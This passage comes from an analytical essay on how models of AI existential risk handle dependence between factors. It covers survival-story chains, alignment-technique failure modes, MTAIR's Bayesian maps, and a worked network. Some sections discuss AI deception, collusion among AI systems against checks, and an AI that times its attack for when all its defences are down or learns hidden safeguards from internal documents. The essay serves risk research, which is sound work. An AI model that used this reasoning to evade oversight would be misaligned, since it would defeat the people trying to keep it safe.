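Two of their other figures are wrong. They report a risk of roughly 24% to 81% for a hesitant pessimist, who gives each story a chance of between 5% and 25%. The lower end should be 32%, which is 0.75⁴; their 24% is 0.75⁵, as if there were five stories. They also write that the strong optimist thinks survival 6,561 times more likely than the pessimist does, but 6,561 is the ratio between the two chances of destruction. The chances of survival, 99.99% and 34%, differ by a factor of about three.

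### Are the four stories independent?

Cappelen and colleagues write that the challenges to each story are "structurally independent" of the challenges to the others. Their formula is the chain rule, which holds whether or not this is true. But the claim encourages people to assess each story separately and use the answer as a conditional probability. If the stories share a common cause, as in the hard and easy worlds, this shortcut makes the estimated chance that all of them fail too low.

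The claim is also stronger than the paper's own arguments support. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that the challenges to alignment and oversight "overlap to some extent". Fallible people and devices are a problem both for guaranteeing alignment and for oversight. An AI in conflict with humanity over resources is also harder to control.

Competition between developers links even more of the stories. It is the main obstacle to a ban. It is also part of the paper's case against alignment: if a company built a powerful AI that simply left humanity alone, AI companies would go back to work on one they could exploit. The case against oversight includes a similar worry, that developers would use reliable safety tools to build something more powerful and less controllable. If a ban fails because nobody is willing to stop, alignment and oversight are more likely to fail too.

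The success of one layer could also make another more likely to fail. The paper describes a scenario in which a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. A worse safety technology could have made a ban more likely by allowing a frightening accident.

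To see how much this could help, suppose safety tools are equally likely to turn out good or poor. With good tools, a ban fails 70% of the time and oversight fails 20% of the time. With poor tools, a ban fails 30% of the time and oversight fails 80% of the time. Each fails half the time overall, but both fail together only 19% of the time, compared with 25% if their failures were independent. Cappelen and colleagues don't estimate the size of this effect or the effect of competition, so comparing the two is a matter of judgment.

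Dependence also matters within the oversight story, but there it lowers the risk. Oversight must work for thousands of years, and a single failure could destroy humanity. If the risk is 0.1% a year and each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one failure in 3,000 years is 95%. If instead 0.1% is the chance that the method doesn't work at all, and a method that survives its first year works forever, the total risk is still 0.1%. Cappelen and colleagues expect something closer to the first case, because new AI abilities will keep appearing and existing safety methods will be inadequate for some of them for a while.

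### When oversight depends on alignment

In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) argues that even someone with no opinion about the four stories should put the risk above 6.25%. If AI becomes extremely powerful, people will probably use AI to oversee AI. Such oversight works only if the overseeing AI is aligned, so it doesn't help once alignment has failed.

He divides oversight into methods that depend on aligned AI and methods that don't. He keeps the 50% chance of success for oversight as a whole and splits it equally between the two. If alignment fails, only the 25% for methods that don't need aligned AI is left, so oversight fails 75% of the time. The risk becomes:

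0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.375%

Grossi calls this an increase of roughly 33%, but going from 6.25% to 9.375% is an increase of 50%.

He then adds another overlap by counting a ban on powerful AI as a form of oversight, since a ban is also a crude way to stop dangerous systems. If the ban has failed, that form of oversight is unavailable. Splitting the 50% three ways leaves 16.7% for methods that need neither aligned AI nor a ban. Oversight then fails 83.3% of the time, and the risk is 10.4%.

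The dependence Grossi describes is plausible, but his numbers come from the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to options when there is no reason to favour any of them. He notes that the principle is controversial. One problem is that the answer depends on how someone lists the options. If a forecaster lists three separate methods that don't need aligned AI (human inspection, monitoring of computer chips and physical shutdown switches) and one that does, the same procedure gives 7.8%. With nine methods that need aligned AI and one that doesn't, it gives 11.9%.

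The equal split also conflicts with his assumption that AI-based oversight works whenever AI is aligned. Since alignment has a 50% chance, AI-based oversight must have at least a 50% chance, but he gives it 25%. If AI-based oversight accounts for the whole 50% he allows for oversight, nothing is left for other methods and the risk is 12.5%. If other methods have a separate 50% chance of working when alignment fails, the risk stays at 6.25%. Indifference doesn't determine where in this range the risk lies.

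Cappelen and colleagues' 50% estimate for oversight already assumes that alignment has failed, so a forecaster who applied that assumption has nothing to correct. Grossi's argument applies to a forecaster who reached 50% by thinking about oversight in general, including cases where the AI systems are helpful.

Grossi shows how unstable such estimates are by considering survival stories that nobody has thought of. Adding one "other" story with a 50% chance halves the risk to 3.1%. If "other" contains four stories with a 50% chance each, the risk falls to 0.39%. He concludes that there is no sensible basis for assigning a probability to the unknown stories, and so probably none for giving a single probability of doom. The same reasoning counts against treating his 9.4% or 10.4% as an estimate of the actual risk.

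### When a failed ban makes things worse

Grossi also argues that trying to ban AI could weaken the later protections if the ban fails. He compares this to nuclear power, where accidents led countries to cut research and, he suggests, left them with older, less safe reactors. In his AI scenario, research funding dries up after a frightening incident, but a powerful AI eventually emerges anyway, mostly by improving itself, and people have outdated tools for controlling it. The AI might also see from the historical record that humanity tried to prevent its existence, and conclude that people are a threat.

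The formula can include this effect, since its terms for alignment and oversight are conditional on the ban having failed. But those terms average over cases where governments tried hard to impose a ban and cases where nobody tried. Someone deciding whether to support a ban needs to know how the probabilities differ between those cases. Similarly, Cappelen and colleagues say in a footnote that the probability of doom given a particular strategy may be more useful for choosing strategies than the overall probability.

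For example, suppose extremely powerful AI is feasible, and there is a 25% chance that alignment and oversight both fail if nobody attempts a ban. An attempt with a 50% chance of success still reduces the risk unless a failed attempt raises the chance that both fail above 50%. If the attempt has only a 10% chance of success, raising the chance that both fail to 28% is enough to cancel the benefit.

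A failed ban could also help by giving researchers more time before powerful systems arrive. Cappelen and colleagues think careful restrictions on powerful chips could let relatively safe AI research continue, which would avoid some of the damage in Grossi's scenario. The size and even the direction of the effect probably depend on what the ban prohibits.

### Does the product give an upper bound?

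In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, the philosopher Leonard Dung objects that the four stories leave out some ways to survive. For instance, many superhuman AI systems might exist and stop one another from taking over. People would not be overseeing these systems in any normal sense, and many might be misaligned. Leaving out ways to survive makes the estimated risk too high, so Dung treats the estimate as an upper bound. Arguments like Carlsmith's leave out some routes to catastrophe, so they give a lower bound. Dung proposes using both methods to get a range. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

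Cappelen and colleagues accepted in their reply that their model gives an upper bound, and were happy to add a fifth story for worlds with many powerful AI systems. But they doubt that the overestimate is very large. They compare their task to predicting whether a friend will skip a party, where some other reason is unlikely once you have considered illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter. The comparison overstates the case for their list, because people have seen friends miss many parties but have never seen humanity survive superhuman AI.

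A fifth story with a 50% chance of success would halve the moderate optimist's 6.25%, while one with a 10% chance would only lower it to 5.6%. This chance is hard to assess because it has to be estimated on the assumption that alignment has failed. Cappelen and colleagues sketch a simple model in which some fraction of the AI systems are aligned and bargain for a similar fraction of the world's resources, enough for humanity to survive. This requires alignment to succeed in some systems and fail in others. If all developers use the same flawed technique, there may be no aligned systems to bargain. Dung's version can work without any aligned systems, but only if the misaligned ones don't cooperate against humanity.

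The product is an upper bound only if its conditional probabilities are right. A forecaster who updates too little on the failure of the earlier stories, the error Soares warned about, will probably set the failure rate for oversight too low. This lowers the estimate, while leaving out stories raises it, and either effect could be larger. In Carlsmith's chain, leaving out routes and updating too little both lower the estimate, so it is safer to treat his 5% as a lower bound than the moderate optimist's 6.25% as an upper bound.

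### Which alignment techniques fail together

The four survival stories are broad. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines one of them in more detail by looking at the techniques researchers propose for aligning AI. Florian Mai is a machine learning researcher at the University of Bonn.

They start with a single technique that fails 1% of the time and compare it with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, all of them fail in one case in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all of them fail 10% of the time, and the single technique is ten times safer. Even a slight dependence would make the one-in-ten-billion figure far too low. If there were a one-in-a-million chance of some condition that defeated all ten, the risk would be about 10,000 times higher.

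Dung and Mai call a condition under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing a failure mode. They consider seven:

- **Cost:** developers are unwilling or unable to pay what safety costs, usually in lost performance.
- **Capability:** AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** early in development, AI systems acquire a strong tendency to pretend to be aligned.
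- **Collusion:** AI systems cooperate to defeat techniques that use one system to check another.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave much more widely. In one experiment, models trained to write insecure code did this.
- **Evaluation:** judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- **Generalisation:** a system behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

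The comparison covers seven techniques. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and the model is trained to give answers like the ones they prefer. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI does the rating instead, using written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model in the hope that the stronger model will outperform it. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.

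In representation engineering, researchers find the patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, trains a stronger system on the combined result, and repeats the process.

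The table below gives Dung and Mai's verdicts on whether each condition could defeat each technique:

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Evaluation | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
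| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation share nearly all their failure modes, and every condition that could make RLHF fail could also make the other two fail. All three are cheap because they fit the way companies already train models, but relying on the same training process also exposes them to the same problems.

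In their table, Dung and Mai mark deception and collusion as not being failure modes of iterated amplification, but in the text they write that AI systems working on different subtasks may deceive people or collude. If the text is right, iterated amplification has four failure modes instead of two, which weakens their claim that it and Scientist AI are promising because they have the fewest failure modes. The mismatch for Scientist AI is smaller, since they count capability as a failure mode in the text and mark it as unclear in the table.

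### Pairing debate with representation engineering

Dung and Mai think that debate and representation engineering could work well together. Debate is the only fairly affordable technique in the table that deception doesn't threaten, because each side has a reason to expose the other's lies. Representation engineering is vulnerable to deception but can withstand most of the conditions that threaten debate. According to the table, only dangerous generalisation could make both fail.

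A rough calculation shows how much the overlaps could matter. Suppose each condition has a 10% chance of occurring, independently of the others, and always defeats the techniques marked "yes". RLHF then fails 41% of the time. The chance stays at 41% that RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation all fail, whereas multiplying their separate failure rates would give 9%. Representation engineering alone fails 19% of the time, and adding debate lowers this to 13%.

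The benefit of adding debate depends on the failure modes being independent. Representation engineering fails if AI systems deceive people, and debate fails if they collude with each other. Deception and collusion could easily occur together, since a system that hides its aims has an obvious reason to cooperate with others that share them. If they always occurred together, the chance that both techniques fail would be 19%, and debate would add no protection.

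Judging by the table, Scientist AI would be an even better complement to representation engineering, because no condition is marked as defeating both. However, Dung and Mai expect private AI companies to be unwilling to accept a less capable system like Scientist AI, and suggest that publicly funded projects might. If there were a 90% chance that developers refused to use Scientist AI, both techniques would fail about 17% of the time, even ignoring the conditions marked "unclear".

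It is also unclear whether these techniques can be combined. Debate assumes that a system learns its abilities and its alignment in the same process, but companies now train most abilities first and align the model afterwards. Dung and Mai call for research on adding debate to the companies' process, and note that nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice.

The table contains two researchers' judgments, which they describe as highly exploratory and uncertain. It doesn't give how likely each condition is or how often it defeats a technique, and both are needed to work out how often techniques fail together. Two techniques that share a very rare failure mode might still fail almost independently.

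Dung and Mai's choice of failure modes also makes the overlap look larger. They deliberately chose general conditions that could affect many kinds of technique and left out specific ones, such as the possibility that in a debate it is easier to persuade people of a falsehood than of the truth. They also left out monitoring, safety testing and government controls, which might fail for different reasons. Researchers have measured shared failures in simpler safeguards. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes a seven-layer defence against harmful prompts in which failures were positively correlated for every pair of layers that could be measured. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) attributes most of a similar association to some harmful behaviours being easier to elicit than others.

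### An adversary that chooses its moment

Dung told Foom, an online magazine, that there had been little systematic thinking about what defence in depth means for AI, even though several leading companies say they use it. When the article appeared on LessWrong, a commenter objected that studying correlations is of little use against an intelligent adversary, which can make failures coincide that would normally happen separately. The article's author accepted the criticism.

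An adversary can do this by waiting, without breaking any of the defences. If four defences are each down half the time, independently, the chance that all four are down on a random occasion is 6.25%. An AI that could see which defences were down and wait through 50 separate occasions would have a 96% chance of finding at least one when all four were down.

*The solution to alignment is many not one* argues that if the AI can't tell which defences are working, its first attempt has only a 6.25% chance of success, and a failed attempt may alert people to the danger. Keeping safeguards secret and changing them without notice could therefore hold the risk closer to what it would be if the defences failed independently. But the four defences would then share a weakness, because an AI that gained access to a company's internal documents could learn about all of them at once.

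## The MTAIR project: from a map of disagreements to a numerical model

Carlsmith's premises and the four survival stories each put a handful of factors in a fixed order. Members of the Modeling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR) wanted to map a larger set of disputed questions about AI risk, draw an arrow wherever the answer to one question affects the answer to another, and eventually attach probabilities. The arrows make dependence explicit, so someone who changes one estimate can see which others may have to change too.

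### The diagram of cruxes

MTAIR grew out of a diagram that Cottier and Shah (2019) published in *Clarifying Some Key Hypotheses in AI Alignment*. The diagram's boxes include cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's view of the risk or of how to reduce it. One crux is whether AI abilities will jump suddenly on the way to AGI. A sudden jump would leave less time to notice mistakes, which would weaken the case for a strategy of correcting them as they appear.

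The diagram has no probabilities. Cottier and Shah describe its arrows as "flows of evidence or soft relations", and a missing arrow doesn't necessarily mean they saw no link. When a reader suggested an arrow from goal-directed AI to the failure to give AI its intended goals, one of them replied that it might make sense, but that the link wasn't strong enough to justify the clutter.

That is reasonable in a sketch, but it causes trouble if someone later turns the sketch into a Bayesian network. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table giving each variable's probability for every combination of its direct causes' values. In the network, every link left out for tidiness becomes an assumption of conditional independence. If no arrow runs from A to B, and A isn't downstream of B, then A carries no extra information about B once you know B's direct causes.

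Another reader noticed that the diagram covers technical questions but leaves out whether AI researchers will be careful by default. This was acknowledged in the reply as a crux. How careful researchers are could also be a common cause, since careless ones would be worse at both preventing failures and correcting them.

### What MTAIR built

MTAIR's first year of funding came through the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander led the project, which published its map in 2021 as a series of eight posts, *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*. A summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, followed in 2022. The map runs from analogies and general beliefs about intelligence, through the ways advanced AI might arrive and improve, to safety research and the ways things could go wrong.

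Much of it concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do, or quickly learn to do, almost all the economically relevant information processing that people do. The team drew the map in Analytica, a program for building visual models that can also do calculations.

An arrow in the map shows that information about one question should change the estimate for another, whether or not the first causes the second. In *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, an arrow runs from the date of HLMI to the number of breakthroughs still needed, because an early date would suggest that few remain. This is a valid way to represent dependence, but it can mislead someone choosing a policy. For example, a ban that delayed HLMI by ten years would not increase the number of breakthroughs needed to build it.

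### Following one crux through the map

One of the map's upstream cruxes is whether gains in intelligence become rapidly harder above the human level. If they don't, an intelligence explosion is more likely, in which AI speeds up AI research until progress is extremely fast. For an explosion, the map also requires that intelligence have no low ceiling and that slow physical processes not hold research back. In an explosion, economic growth keeps accelerating. Without one, the same crux still affects the takeoff speed, which is the team's term for how fast it expects the economy to grow after HLMI.

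Takeoff speed then affects several later parts of the map, which *Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence* describes. Faster progress leaves less time to catch and fix misbehaving systems, so misaligned HLMI becomes more likely. Faster growth also puts the leading project further ahead, which makes it more likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage (enough power to overcome any opposition). Faster growth also makes society more likely to depend on AI, so that people can't simply switch it off.

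One type of catastrophe in the map requires the leading project both to gain a decisive advantage and to be misaligned. A fast takeoff makes both more likely, so multiplying their average probabilities would tend to underestimate the chance that both happen.

The other type, loss of control, happens only if no project gains a decisive advantage. AI systems might gradually steer society towards poor substitutes for what people want, or many misaligned systems might take power together. Both scenarios require misaligned AI and probably a society that depends on it, which a fast takeoff makes more likely. But a fast takeoff also makes it more likely that one project gains a decisive advantage, which would rule out loss of control. Assuming independence could make this estimate too high or too low, depending on which effect is larger.

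(A third loss-of-control scenario, in which people use AI to compete until they destroy most of what they value, doesn't require misalignment.)

The team also summarised how four positions, including those of alignment researcher Paul Christiano and economist Robin Hanson, answer the main questions about takeoff.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion? | yes | yes | no | no |
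| Sudden jump around HLMI, apart from self-improvement? | yes | no | no | no |
| Economic growth after HLMI | accelerating, with no significant doublings on the way | accelerating, with doublings of about a year on the way | doubles in weeks to months | doubles in years or longer |
| Many comparably powerful systems? | no | yes | yes | yes |

The second and fourth answers are opposites in every column, because the first project to make a sudden jump would probably leave the others behind. If someone gave the four positions equal weight and averaged the answers to each question separately, a sudden jump would get a probability of 25% and many comparable systems would get 75%. Multiplying these gives a 19% chance of both, even though none of the four positions includes that combination.

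Deception is another factor that enters the map in several places. *Modeling Risks From Learned Optimization* deals with the possibility that training produces a system that searches for ways to achieve a goal of its own. For this to end in what the team calls an inner alignment failure, four things must happen:

1. HLMI contains such a system.
2. Its goal matches the intended one in training but not in other settings.
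3. The mismatch is dangerous.
4. People fail to stop the system from being deployed.

Deception makes the mismatch more dangerous and makes it harder for people to see that they should stop deployment. Someone who assumes step 3 has happened should therefore give deception more weight when estimating step 4. Deception also makes an AI more likely to seek influence, which contributes to the failure modes described above.

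The map doesn't treat every kind of evidence this carefully. For the first two steps, the team considers analogies with present-day machine learning, companies and human evolution. It combines them using a naive Bayes classifier, which treats pieces of evidence as independent given whether the hypothesis is true. If each analogy doubled the odds, the three together would raise a 50% probability to 89%, but if all three rested on the same underlying point, the probability should rise only to 67%. Companies are made of people, so at least the analogies with companies and human evolution may overlap.

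### The missing numbers

The 2021 posts on takeoff, learned optimisation and failure modes contain some provisional numbers but no probability of catastrophe. For example, the team proposed counting up to 9 remaining breakthroughs as few, 10 to 100 as intermediate and more than 100 as a huge number, but had not settled what a breakthrough was. It planned to represent growth after HLMI with a lognormal distribution, which can spread an estimate over several orders of magnitude. It also proposed treating a project as having taken over economically once it produced more than half of world GDP.

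Some of the structure was also provisional. The team considered the logic of the failure modes too binary and acknowledged that it left out worlds where some HLMI systems are aligned and others are not.

The team planned to get further information from experts. According to *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, it didn't start by asking them for probabilities because experts disagree about what terms such as HLMI mean and might therefore be estimating different things. Instead, participants would sort cards labeled with AI safety terms into groups and explain their choices, adding or duplicating cards if necessary. The researchers would then compare how different experts understood the subject.

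The plan also allowed experts to change the model's structure. For instance, an expert asked about hardware progress might answer that it depends on whether early AI speeds up economic growth. The team could then add an arrow from economic growth to hardware progress and ask for one estimate with faster growth and another without it. A single overall estimate would not have captured this dependence.

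By the time of that post, the team had tested card sorting internally but not with outside experts, and had not worked out how to summarise the results. It does not appear to have published any results since. The numerical model that project members released in 2023 used estimates that Open Philanthropy had already collected from reviewers of Carlsmith's report.

### The 2023 model

The 2023 model has roughly 150 objects and runs in a web browser. Its core is much simpler than the 2021 map. Users enter a probability for each of Carlsmith's six premises, and the model multiplies them. They can also select the reviewers' answers. The median reviewer's figures imply a 9.15% chance of existential catastrophe. A few reviewers have no figure because they were reluctant to accept how Carlsmith divided up the problem.

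The model can also represent disagreement among the reviewers. For each premise, it converts their probabilities to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and fits a normal distribution to them. Converting back to probabilities gives a logit-normal distribution between 0 and 1, which is a second-order distribution because it covers possible values of a probability. The model then randomly draws a value for each premise, multiplies the six values, and repeats the process many times.

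When the spread among the reviewers is included, the result has a 50% chance of being below 1% and a 10% chance of being above roughly 15%. The project members interpret these as the chances that an expert would reach each conclusion. But the reviewers' actual median was 9.15%, so a typical simulated expert is far more optimistic than a typical reviewer.

Independent sampling is probably a large part of the reason. The project members say the model draws the six values independently, although they think the real covariances are probably not zero. A simulated expert can therefore combine one reviewer's pessimism about alignment with another's optimism about whether AI could take over. One low value is enough to make the product small, and six independent draws usually include at least one.

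If the six values instead always rose and fell together, the median of the product would equal the product of the six medians, so adding spread would not lower it. In the 2023 model, adding spread around Carlsmith's estimates lowers the median from 5% to about 0.75%.

The average behaves differently. For two uncertain probabilities x and y, writing E for the average:

E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

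The covariance, cov(x, y), is positive when x and y tend to be high together. It is zero when they are drawn independently, so the average of the product stays the same as long as each premise's average does. In the model, the average of the product falls very slightly, because adding spread keeps each premise's median fixed but shifts its average a little.

A rough calculation shows how much the independence assumption can matter. It uses Carlsmith's probabilities as medians and gives the log-odds of each a standard deviation of 1. For a premise with a median of 40%, about two-thirds of the values then lie between 20% and 64%.

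| How the six values are drawn | Median product | Average product | One-in-ten chance of exceeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | about 3% | 4.8% | about 11% |
| All rise and fall together | 5.1% | about 12% | about 35% |

Reviewers' answers probably lie somewhere between these extremes. One could preserve their actual pattern simply by multiplying each reviewer's six answers first and then fitting a distribution to the products. Whether the higher average is a better estimate of the risk still depends on whether the answers are correlated because of evidence or temperament.

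### Does uncertainty make catastrophe less likely?

Although the median falls, the average probability barely changes in the model, and people need the average when they decide how much to spend on reducing a risk. The falling median could suggest that being less sure about AI makes the world safer, which the project members call an illusion. Froolow argued for this view in an Effective Altruism Forum post that adds uncertainty to Carlsmith's six estimates.

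They also show that the direction of the effect depends on how someone frames the problem. Suppose catastrophe will happen unless humanity solves six problems. Under this framing, adding uncertainty lowers the median chance of solving all six, so the median risk rises. Restating the same events this way would not change the risk estimate if the inputs were single numbers instead of distributions.

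The members contrast this with the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no other civilisations when there are so many stars. Estimates of the number of civilisations also multiply several uncertain factors. Adding uncertainty to those factors raises the probability that we are alone, because that is the probability that the number falls below a threshold, whereas for AI the quantity of interest is the average.

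Their argument is right for independent estimates, but when the estimates are positively dependent, more spread raises the average, as in the second row of the table. A forecaster who treats the premises as independent may therefore miss a real increase in the average, as well as mistake a falling median for good news.

### Adding the outside view

Carlsmith's argument works through the steps by which a catastrophe could happen, which forecasters call an inside view. The 2023 model combines it with outside views, which compare the argument with broader groups of claims. These outside views are based on how reliable past predictions of catastrophe and of transformative technology have been, how well futurists have done in general, what happens when a more capable species appears, and how unlikely it is that this century is the most important one.

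Users judge how much risk these comparisons imply and decide how much weight to give them. For example, if the inside view puts the risk at 5% and the outside view puts it at 1%, a simple weighted average is 4% when the inside view counts three times as much, and 3% when the two count equally. Participants in a workshop on the model preferred equal weights, which gave the outside view more influence than the default setting.

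The inputs to this average can overlap. The project members warn against counting arguments on each side, because different arguments often share assumptions. Weighting the inputs doesn't remove that problem. Suppose a reviewer lowered all six of her probabilities because long-range forecasts have a poor record. If a user then adds an outside view based on the same record, the model counts the doubt twice.

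### Different worlds behind one premise

The workshop participants were fellows of PIBBSS, an AI safety research programme. They had the most difficulty with what the later premises assume. Premise 3 is that alignment is hard, which doesn't mean that every system is misaligned. A careful company might have an aligned system while a reckless competitor has a misaligned one.

Someone estimating the chance of trillion-dollar damage (premise 4) therefore has to average over very different worlds. In some, aligned AI helps with defence. In others, early accidents have already led to a strong response, or a misaligned system improves too quickly for anyone to respond. In still others, every system is misaligned and people hand over control gradually. The $1 trillion threshold is a poor measure in some of these worlds, such as those where an AI gains power legitimately or through quiet manipulation.

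Merging these worlds makes it harder to condition correctly. Suppose that, given the first three premises, two worlds are equally likely. In one, aligned systems help with defence, and premises 4 and 5 have probabilities of 30% and 10%. In the other, every system is misaligned, and the probabilities are 90% and 70%. Averaging each premise separately gives 60% and 40%, which multiply to a 24% chance that both are true. The correct answer is 33%, because large-scale damage would be evidence for the second world, where premise 5 is more likely.

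Some participants wanted to split premise 3 into one part about whether anyone builds misaligned systems and another about how hard it is to build aligned ones. This would make it easier to consider worlds that contain both aligned and misaligned systems, but premises 4 and 5 would still need separate estimates for the different worlds.

The participants also thought that Carlsmith's chain leans towards optimism. Like Soares, they wanted a model in which survival requires many things to go right, but to balance Carlsmith's chain rather than replace it. The project members agreed that the choice between these framings is uncertain. They considered adapting an argument in which avoiding catastrophe requires technical alignment, good deployment decisions and coordination, but the 2023 model contains only Carlsmith's chain.

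Using both models would not by itself settle how the factors depend on each other. If the two models describe the same events and use correct conditional probabilities, they must give the same answer. If their answers differ, someone has left out a route or misjudged a probability, and averaging the answers would hide which mistake was made.

### Extracting networks with language models

In his master's thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Meyer (2025) estimates that MTAIR's manual approach took 200 to 400 hours of expert work per model (chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations*). He also notes that the models were hard to update and that each represented only one worldview. The thesis presents AMTAIR, a system that uses language models to turn written arguments into Bayesian networks.

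AMTAIR works in two stages. First, a language model extracts a text's main claims and which claims influence which, and writes them in an adapted version of ArgDown, a notation for mapping arguments. Second, the system generates questions about the probabilities that this structure requires. It answers them using figures in the text or by translating words into numbers. For example, "very likely" might become 85%. It records the answers in BayesDown, an extension of ArgDown that Meyer developed, and ordinary software then builds the network.

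Meyer separated the stages after his first attempt went badly. About half of the claims were subtly wrong, several arrows pointed backwards, the probabilities had no clear connection to the source, and repeated runs produced different structures. He planned to check the system against MTAIR's results and expert judgment. He reports that the system successfully extracted Carlsmith's argument, but calls extraction imperfect and validation preliminary.

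Drawing arrows from effects to causes can add a false dependence to the network and remove a real one. Suppose fast takeoff and misalignment are separate causes of catastrophe, so an arrow runs from each of them to catastrophe. The network then treats the two causes as independent until it is known whether a catastrophe happened. If both arrows are reversed, catastrophe becomes a common cause of the other two. The network can then make them dependent before the outcome is known, but it treats them as independent afterward. They should be dependent at that point, because after a catastrophe, learning that takeoff was slow would usually make misalignment a more likely explanation.

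The numbers can also conflict with each other. In one of Meyer's examples of BayesDown, human disempowerment has a 20% probability. Existential catastrophe has a 95% probability if disempowerment happens and 0.1% if it doesn't. Together these imply a 19% chance of catastrophe, but the example lists it as 5%. That figure would be consistent with the conditional probabilities only if the chance of disempowerment were also about 5%. A program could catch this error by recalculating each overall probability from the conditional ones.

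Other errors are harder to catch that way. Meyer's chapter gives two lists of Carlsmith's premises, one in the text and one in the footnotes. They differ from each other and from the six premises in Carlsmith's original report. The first list's probabilities multiply to 6.4% and the second's to 4.5%, both fairly close to Carlsmith's 5%. Someone who checked only the final probability could accept either list, even though the steps and their conditions are different.

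Meyer recognises that factors may be correlated in ways a network leaves out. His approach is to assume independence at first, use sensitivity analysis to find where that matters, and add correlations there. But an analysis that changes one probability at a time can't reveal the effect of a missing common cause, because the network's arrows stay the same in every trial. Meyer also mentions calculating best and worst cases for unknown correlations, which would show how much a missing link could matter.

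Better language models should make fewer extraction errors, but they can't recover a dependence that the text doesn't contain. If a writer gives probabilities for two safeguards but never discusses whether they would fail together, the system has to guess or get the answer from a person.

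## A Bayesian network of AI risk worked through by hand

MTAIR's 2021 map was too unfinished to calculate with, and its 2023 model went back to Carlsmith's single chain. A 2022 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum contains a complete Bayesian network of 11 yes-or-no variables, with every probability needed to calculate it. The first section's example of a feasible AGI that someone may or may not build comes from this essay. Its author specialises in modelling complex inferences rather than in AI. The network is small enough to check by hand and to recalculate with the dependence removed.

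### Chains, common causes and common effects

Every Bayesian network combines three basic patterns. In one of them, the chain, one variable affects a second, which affects a third. In the essay's network, an AI gains more power if society's systems are vulnerable, and that power makes it more likely to cause a catastrophe. Someone who already knows whether the AI has enough power learns nothing more about the risk from hearing that society is vulnerable.

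A common cause is a variable with arrows to several others. One example is whether someone has a viable design for an AI, because without one the AI can neither have misaligned goals nor escape human control. Evidence that an AI has misaligned goals is therefore also evidence that it can escape control.

A common effect is a variable with arrows running into it from several others. Its causes can be independent at first but become dependent once the effect is known. Suppose that affordable hardware and a viable design each have a 65% chance, independently, and that someone builds an AGI whenever both exist. If we learn that nobody built one, the chance that a viable design exists falls to 39%. If we also learn that the hardware was affordable, that chance falls to zero.

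### The variables and their tables

The author borrows a structure from legal reasoning, in which a suspect needs the means, the motive and the opportunity. For an AI, the means are enough power to cause an existential catastrophe, the motive is misaligned goals, and the opportunity is the ability to escape human control. The AI also has to exist, and people's incentive to build and deploy it matters too.

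Five variables have no arrows running into them, so each needs only one probability. The values for 2070 are:

| Starting variable | Probability |
|---|---|
| The hardware for an AGI is available and affordable | 65% |
| Someone has a viable design | 65% |
| Society's systems are vulnerable enough for an AI to cause a catastrophe | 20% |
| Users poorly understand the system they put the AI into | 40% |
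| Users cannot see the AI's dangerous features | 50% |

Each of the other six has a conditional probability table, with one row for every combination of its direct causes:

| Variable | Direct causes | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned goals | Design, users' understanding of the system | 80% if they understand it poorly, 60% if well; 0% without a design |
| Escape from control | The same two | The same |
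| Enough power | Design, vulnerable society | 100% with both, otherwise 0% |
| Incentive to build and deploy | The three dangers above, and whether users can see them | 80% if users can't see them; otherwise 1% to 80% |
| AGI built | Hardware, design, incentive | 95% with the incentive, 50% without; 0% if hardware or design is missing |
| Catastrophe | The three dangers, AGI built, incentive | 95% with the incentive, 10% without; 0% if any danger is absent or there is no AGI |

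The incentive has the most complicated table. When users can see what the AI is like, its entries are:

| What users see | Enough power for a catastrophe | Not enough power |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned and uncontrollable | 1% | 1% |
| Misaligned but controllable | 60% | 70% |
| Aligned but uncontrollable | 30% | 70% |
| Aligned and controllable | 70% | 80% |

### From the tables to 1.6%

The author puts the chance that a misaligned AGI causes an existential catastrophe at 1.68% by 2070 and 6.53% by 2100. If someone has built an AGI by then, the figures are 5.32% and 11.22%. Because a catastrophe requires an AGI, each conditional figure is the overall risk divided by the chance that someone builds an AGI by that year. The network puts that chance at 31.55% for 2070, and 1.68% divided by 31.55% is 5.32%.

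The 2070 figure takes five steps to reproduce from the central values in the tables. (The numbers in these steps, and in the variations that follow, are calculations from the essay's tables rather than results its author published.)

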